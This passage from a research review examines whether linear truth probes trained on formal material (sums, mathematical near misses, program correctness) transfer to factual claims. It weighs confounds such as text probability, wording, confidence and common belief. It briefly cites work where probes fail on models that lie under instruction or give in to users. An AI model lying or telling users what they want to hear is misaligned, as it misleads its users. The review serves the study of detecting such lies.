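The asymmetry in the first row remains after accounting for trivia being the easier target. On trivia, the inference probe achieved 89% of the trivia probe's advantage over guessing, while on inference, the trivia probe achieved only 24% of the inference probe's advantage. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the inference probe found a general signal also present in trivia, and that the trivia probe relied on something specific to trivia. The two probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

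Transfer from formal to factual material resembles the direction of transfer that worked. Poulis and colleagues found the same asymmetry between equations and cities, so a probe's failure to transfer from facts to a formal task is weak evidence about transfer the other way. The trivia direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained stayed near chance on mathematical word problems, even with 48,540 training questions, but a direction trained on mathematics might still work on trivia.

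Predicting whether the model approves its own answer is much less useful than predicting whether the answer is correct. On trivia, Gemma approved 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so its yes-or-no verdicts have an AUROC of only 0.65 for correctness. When the probes had to predict whether the second answer was correct, transfer was close to chance in both directions. The experiment is evidence that a signal of the model's approval of its own answers can transfer from an inference task to facts, but catching confident mistakes requires a signal that differs from the model's own verdict.

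### Near misses in mathematics

A false mathematical statement is easy to detect if it mixes up subjects, as in "The integers are a tree." Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested probes on harder falsehoods called near misses. "S₃ is an abelian group" is a near miss because the symmetric group S₃, which consists of the six ways to rearrange three objects, belongs to the broader class of groups but not to the narrower class of abelian groups. It is not abelian because the result of two rearrangements can depend on their order.

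Gangloff wrote 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c", including 264 about near misses. The statements cover 18 objects and structures from algebra, graph theory and topology. For each structure, Gangloff trained a probe on statements about the other structures and tested it on the one left out, scoring only near misses and genuine members. The AUROC was about 0.85 in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 in one with 32 billion.

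When Gangloff averaged out the information about the structure, leaving only the object and the wording, the AUROC fell to between 0.41 and 0.43, so the probes were not just learning which objects belong to many structures. In the larger model, the original probe also got all 72 direct comparisons right, such as which of the integers and S₃ form an abelian group.

A baseline that used only word counts had an AUROC of 0.20 on the structure left out of training. This below-chance score probably comes from the word "not". The statements cover 217 pairs of an object and a structure, and in most of them the object does not belong to the structure, often because it comes from another branch of mathematics. "Not" therefore usually makes a training statement true. The test omits the unrelated pairs, and genuine members outnumber near misses, so "not" usually makes a test statement false. The probe's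 0.85 is more convincing because relying on "not" would have made it rank the test statements backwards and lowered its score.

Gangloff concludes from this that the structures share a truth direction. The result is direct evidence about the truth of formal statements, but only indirect evidence about transfer to facts, because Gangloff did not test the probe on factual claims. The test was also fairly narrow. When Gangloff left out abelian groups, the training data still contained groups, rings and fields, with the same objects and sentence templates. Leaving out all of algebra would be a stricter test. Many of the statements are also textbook knowledge, so a model could recall them instead of working them out.

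Most of Gangloff's paper is about concept vectors, which are simpler to compute than a probe. A concept vector is the average activation on texts about one concept minus the average across all concepts. Unlike the probe, these vectors did not separate true statements from false ones. The true statement "The integers are not a field" scored about the same as the false statement "The integers are a field". Texts about S₃ scored higher on the vector for abelian groups than texts about the integers did, even though the integers are an abelian group and S₃ is not. Gangloff suggests this is because S₃ is the standard first example of a group that isn't abelian, so texts about it discuss the same ideas. Mathematical text can therefore yield a direction that detects only the topic, unless the training data contrast true claims with false ones.

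### Correct programs

Literature searches found no experiment that trains a probe on code and tests it on factual claims. They also found no truth probe trained on claims about a program's output, such as "This program prints 7", although a computer can label these by running the program. The closest studies use probes that predict whether a program is correct, and they test transfer only from one kind of code to another.

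*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote up to ten solutions to each programming problem, and the researchers labeled a solution correct if it passed every test. They then showed each model its own solutions, asked whether each one was correct, and recorded the activation just before the reply. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, which contains programming-contest puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The researchers also tested transfer between Python, C++ and Java.

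The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether the program is correct. The last column uses the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the predictor.

| Model and test | Probe trained on the target | Transferred probe | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, puzzles to practical tasks | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-Coder, practical tasks to puzzles | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-Coder, new language | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
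| gpt-oss, puzzles to practical tasks | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss, practical tasks to puzzles | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss, new language | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

All the transferred probes beat guessing, but they did little or no better than the model's confidence, which needs no labeled examples. Their largest lead, 0.03 for Qwen3-Coder in a new language, was not statistically significant.

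Much of what transferred was information about which problems are hard. When Campos and colleagues compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem after a change of language, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 for either model. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its probe predicts whether a program will be correct from the model's activation for the prompt alone, before the model has written any code that could contain a mistake. Even prompt length predicts, better than chance, whether the first attempt will pass.

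Campos and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's verdict on its program was right. When trained on one benchmark and tested on another, ordinary probes scored 0.48 to 0.52, no better than guessing. They then looked for six dimensions that control the verdict, chosen so that copying them from one program's activation into another's would also transfer the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, a probe restricted to these dimensions scored 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe. Probes on six random dimensions scored between 0.48 and 0.61, so the gain did not come from using fewer dimensions. The method gave no significant advantage in gpt-oss.

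In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) made pairs of programs that differed only in one small fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. Irrelevant features, such as variable names and programming style, were therefore the same within each pair. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to these pairs separated them accurately but did not transfer to ranking solutions that models had written. Precise formal labels and closely matched pairs were not enough for transfer, even within code.

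Small faults are still useful for checking what a probe detects. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) used them to test probes on six diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked sequence. The results suggested that the probes detected more than programming style, but they did not consistently outperform the models' confidence.

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) describes the closest result for claims about program output, an experiment by Jin and Rinard. They trained a model on programs that move a robot around a grid, and linear probes on its activations recovered the program's current and future states. A model can therefore hold the information needed to judge a claim about what a program will do, but the experiment did not test whether it represents such a claim as true or false. The success of one-operation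 equations cannot settle this, because following a program also requires tracking variables and branches. A direct test would train a probe on true and false claims about the output of short programs that the model can follow, then apply it unchanged to factual statements.

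## Whether the feature that transfers is truth

A probe trained on sums can rank statements about cities correctly without detecting truth, as long as it detects some property that correlates with truth in both sets. That property could stop correlating with truth on claims that nobody can check, where there are no labels to reveal the probe's errors. The main candidates for this property are how probable the text is, how confident the model is, what people commonly believe, and what answer the context calls for.

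### An objection about labels

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Last-layer probes trained on six other topics correctly classified 83% of statements of scientific facts but only 41% of negated ones. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53%.

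Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the underlying problem would remain even with better data. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can label without dispute, so they leave out questions such as whether a higher minimum wage causes unemployment. Among the statements that remain, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe for any of these would do well in training and testing.

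Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets partly in response to such criticism, but they concede that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues partly answer the objection about negation. When they trained new non-linear probes on negated statements, the AUROC did not fall. This suggests that the earlier failure came from the probes and that the model still represented the difference between true and false.

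Formal labels weaken the objection, because a computer can label statements that nobody has written down, believed or looked up. But they have a similar limitation. A computer can label only statements that computation can settle, so no number of these labels can distinguish "true" from "true and checkable by computation".

A second objection is that an accurate probe may not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions depend entirely on the uncle's advice but are not his views. Citing Harding, they list three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the model uses it, and it can misrepresent the property. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence that the second condition holds. Someone who only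 wants to catch false claims would not need the model to use the pattern, provided the relation between the pattern and truth stayed the same on new claims.

### Probable text

Language models learn to predict text, and true sentences are often more probable than false ones. To test whether their truth probes detected only probability, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. They trained probes to tell the two kinds of text apart, then tested these probes on true and false statements.

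They also measured how closely truth correlates with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives each statement. If half the statements are true and the log probabilities are normally distributed within each group, a correlation of r corresponds to a separation of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²).

A detector of probability alone would then have an AUROC of Φ(d/√2).

| Statements | Correlation of truth and log probability | AUROC of a pure probability detector |
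|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Translations | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | 0.003 |

The correlation reverses for negated statements because LLaMA-2-70B still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did well on translations but worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where probability and truth were opposed. Probes trained on cities and negated cities were 96% accurate on negated translations in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% accurate in the 70-billion one. A probability detector would misclassify almost all of those negated statements, so these probes must detect something else.

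The transfer from number comparisons to ordinary translations is weaker evidence that the probe detects truth rather than probability, since a probability detector would also do well on ordinary translations. The argument against a probability detector depends on the training set, where the model can give false comparisons a higher probability than true ones. Formal statements are well suited to building such sets because a computer can generate true and false sums, record the probability the model gives each, and select sums so that truth and probability are uncorrelated or opposed.

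The intervention results separate truth from probability less clearly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the difference-of-means direction for likely text to false translations had an effect of 0.70, where 1 would make the model treat them as true. The direction from both sets of number comparisons had an effect of only 0.26. In the 70-billion-parameter model the two were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.66. Number comparisons did clearly better only in the reverse test on the larger model, by 1.03 to 0.27. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the likely-text direction works because truth and probability are closely correlated in translations. Repeating the interventions on negated translations would test this, because adding the likely-text direction should then make the model treat true statements as false.

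### Clues in the wording

A probe might also succeed by using clues in the wording. For its wording-only baseline, *How High Is 0.6?* trains classifiers on fragments of each statement, such as single words, pairs of words and short strings of letters.

When trained and tested on the same dataset, they were close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's data, with accuracies between 0.45 and 0.56. They reached 0.62 on common claims and 0.65 on translations, although the translation test was small and its 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 0.76. On number comparisons they reached 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than", so a probe's success within either set is very little evidence about the model.

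The next table compares the same method with Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes on new datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
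| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The classifier scores 0.00 in the last row because it does so well on its own dataset. A fragment such as "than ninety" means that the second number is large, so a "larger than" statement is probably false. By adding up such clues, a classifier can compare the two numbers almost perfectly, so it is wrong every time once the labels are reversed. The 13-billion-parameter model's 0.07 suggests that its probe also relied mainly on which number was larger.

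In the third row, the 70-billion-parameter model did much worse than the smaller one, which is evidence against the idea that truth probes transfer better in larger models. The baseline in that row is also uncertain. The classifier chosen for the comparison had memorized pairs of cities and countries, so it was wrong when "not" reversed the labels. A simpler linear classifier scored 0.47.

Wording can't explain the first two rows. On translations, the probes achieved (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the possible improvement over the wording baseline. But that baseline has no information about the world, so beating it shows only that the model's activations contain something beyond wording. This could be text probability or common belief, so the control with likely text is still needed.

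### The same statement in other words

If a probe detects truth, it should still work after someone rephrases a statement without changing its meaning. Haller and colleagues tested this with typing errors, extra punctuation, the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translation into French and Spanish. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models, using simple true or false statements and three sets of question–answer pairs. They trained and tested each probe on the altered text, so a difference in wording between training and testing could not explain a low score.

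To measure how unfamiliar the altered text was, they used its perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)),

where P is the probability that the model gives each of the N tokens after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is high when the model finds the text hard to predict. In Llama 3.1 8B, linear and non-linear probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the simple statements, and both declined as perplexity rose. The decline was steepest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and nearly absent in Gemma-3 4B. Translation lowered the AUROC even though it did not noticeably raise perplexity.

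Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance to their training data. The model may instead fail to understand the altered text. A typo in an obscure city's name, for example, may leave it unable to tell which city is meant. The decline was just as steep on questions the model answered correctly in an ordinary test, but that doesn't show it could still answer them once they were altered. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B directly whether the simple statements were true, its judgments deteriorated faster than the probes' did, which fits a failure of understanding.

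Formal statements make it easier to test whether the feature that transfers is truth. A program can write the same sum in digits, in English words or in French, without an error-prone translation step, and can check whether the model still answers it correctly. If a probe fails on a version the model can solve, the probe probably depends on the notation.

### Confidence and familiarity

A probe that predicts whether a model's own answer is correct could plausibly be detecting the model's confidence rather than truth. In experiments by Orgad and colleagues and by Campos and colleagues, transferred probes did little better than the model's confidence. To separate the two, a researcher needs answers that the model gives confidently but gets wrong. A program can find many such answers in arithmetic, because it can check millions of sums.

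A truth probe only helps where the model's output is wrong but its activations still indicate the right verdict. Formal labels can reveal such cases, but there may be none.

Familiarity is a related alternative to truth. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies, Maynard and colleagues trained linear probes on sixteen models to separate true statements from all others. They then relabeled statements that are neither true nor false and measured how far each probe's boundary moved. It moved most for statements about things that probably appear in no training data, and less for claims from well-known fiction, so the boundary seems to depend partly on whether the subject appeared in the model's training data.

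Arithmetic can separate familiarity from truth. "5,837 + 1,262 = 7,099" and "5,837 + 1,262 = 7,109" are both unlikely to appear in the training data, but only the first is true. A probe that detects familiarity should score them about the same.

### Common belief

Popular belief is harder to separate from truth, because people are usually right about simple sums and have no opinion about most long ones. People do hold a few formal misconceptions, such as the belief that a group of 23 people is unlikely to include two with the same birthday, when the chance is just over one half under the usual assumptions. A program can label such statements true or false, but there may be too few of them to cover the many ways popular opinion goes wrong.

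Long calculations provide another test. Collin Burns, who led the original work on finding truth directions without labels, has suggested that a feature for "what a human would say" should be close to 50/50 on questions that only a superhuman model can answer, while a feature for the model's own view should be confident. Formal labels could therefore rule out a candidate that predicts human opinion on every subject, provided they cover sums that the model can do but people can't.

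The feature that transfers could still be one that follows calculation in arithmetic and popular opinion in medicine. This is plausible because a model might well have learned arithmetic from many correct examples and medicine from text full of common mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that models contain more than the popular answer. Wen and colleagues report that on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, their method for eliciting skills without labels did about as well as training on human labels. But well-informed people are familiar with the correct answers in TruthfulQA, so the result helps to separate truth from popular error but not from expert opinion.

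### The answer the context calls for

Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary statements did little better than chance when a model gave in to the user or followed an instruction to lie. Even context that doesn't pressure the model can change a probe's output.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed related premises before a statement and measured how much the probe's score changed. In one example, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter, and the statement is that "June" is the correct answer to when New York has its shortest period of daylight. In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained without such premises gave statements an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone. Adding the premises raised this to 0.78 for statements that followed from them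 and lowered it to 0.24 for statements that contradicted them.

The researchers then replaced the premises with random characters or irrelevant sentences. On average, random characters changed the probe's output 1.04 times as much as the real premises had, and irrelevant sentences 0.90 times as much. Training the probe with premises present reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58, which is still a large effect for text irrelevant to the answer.

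Some sensitivity to context is desirable. Another of Schouten and colleagues' datasets describes pictures that the model can't see, so whether "The children are wet" is true depends entirely on the description. The truth direction also seems to help carry this information forward to later statements. When they moved the activations for a premise towards "false" in Llama-2-13B, statements that followed from it became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and statements that contradicted it became more probable.

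Formal statements make it easy to test whether a feature tracks truth or context, because 37 + 15 is 52 whatever comes before it. A program can put the same equation after random characters, a false equation, a professor's mistaken claim or an instruction to lie, and the label stays the same. A feature that tracks the context will then make errors. Passing this test would not show that the feature tracks truth in factual statements, where the context can be real evidence. For example, a model may have good reason to revise its view of a medical claim after reading a professor's opinion.

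### Choosing among a few candidates

Since formal labels can reject many rivals, researchers might use them to choose among features instead of training a probe from scratch. The candidates could come from the label-free search of Burns and colleagues. It looks for a probe p that minimizes, on average over pairs of opposite statements x⁺ and x⁻,

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which rules out outputting 0.5 every time.

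Burns has argued that the search could leave only a few candidates. It is useful for a capable model to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but there is little use in routinely representing whether Bill Gates would think so. If there are only a few such features and truth is one of them, finding it might take only one to three more yes-or-no facts. Ten would be enough to choose among 1,024 candidates. Burns proposed obtaining this information without labels, for instance through the test on superhuman questions, but computed labels could also provide it.

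There may be more than a few candidates. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency requirement, because any feature that gives 1 to one statement in each pair and 0 to the other makes both terms of the formula zero. When Levinstein and Herrmann ran the search on their LLaMA model, a probe in the last layer gave affirmative statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect negation, and its accuracy on truth was only 55%. Burns's argument therefore depends on models having few prominent features of this kind, which logic alone can't establish.

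Suppose that the search does produce a short list. If a candidate is wrong on a fraction ε of formal statements, it agrees with n independent labels with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A candidate feature that is wrong on 2% of the statements has less than a 5% chance of matching all of 149 labels (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049).

| Share of formal statements the candidate gets wrong | Labels needed for a survival chance below 5% |
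|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

A longer list of candidates adds little to the number of labels needed. With 1,023 wrong candidates that each err on 2% of statements, 492 labels are enough to keep the chance that any of them matches every label below 5%. But the labels must be independent samples from the whole range of formal statements, because a few hundred sums of one type could all share the same clue.

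In practice, the truth feature will also make mistakes, because the model does. If it is wrong on 1% of statements, it has only a 22% chance of matching all 149 labels. It would be better to compare candidates' error rates than to reject a candidate for one mistake. If two candidates' errors are independent, telling an error rate of 1% from one of 2% with 95% confidence takes about 800 labels, which a computer can still handle easily.

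The real difficulty is the last row of the table, where a candidate agrees with truth on every formal statement but differs from it on empirical ones. Its ε is 0, and 1ⁿ is 1 for any n, so if we start by considering it as likely as truth, the odds are still even after a million correct sums. A feature that detects faulty calculations could behave this way, and so could the mixture of calculation and popular opinion. The method therefore has to assume that whatever matches truth on formal statements also matches it on facts, which formal labels can't test.

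### What a few trusted facts add

Factual labels can test whether the feature that transfers is truth, at least for some facts. If the false candidate is wrong on 10% of the facts being tested, it has less than a 5% chance of matching all of 29 trusted labels, by the same formula. That is far too few labels to train thousands of weights reliably, but it can be enough to choose between two trained probes.

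The choice of facts matters more than their number. Easy facts, such as the location of Paris, would rarely rule out a candidate feature that tracks popular opinion, because popular opinion is usually right about them. If researchers choose facts on which popular opinion is wrong half the time, such a candidate has a 3% chance of matching all five labels in a set of five. Researchers can test the other candidates the same way, using negated facts to separate truth from text probability and facts placed after a misleading claim to separate it from context.

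The labels must be accurate, because errors in them can favor the wrong candidate. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the scientific facts they used included the statement that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. If a label repeats a popular mistake, the candidate for common belief passes and the truth candidate fails. If each label has a 2% chance of being wrong, even a perfect truth feature has only a 5% chance of agreeing with all 149.

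Trusted labels also exist only for facts that someone has established, so a probe that tracks "accepted by the scientific community" instead of truth could pass every test that uses them. Facts established after the model's training data ends, such as the result of a new drug trial, could reveal this problem if the model can infer the result from what it already knows. These claims were unsettled when the model learned about the subject, which makes them closer to the claims people would need the probe for.
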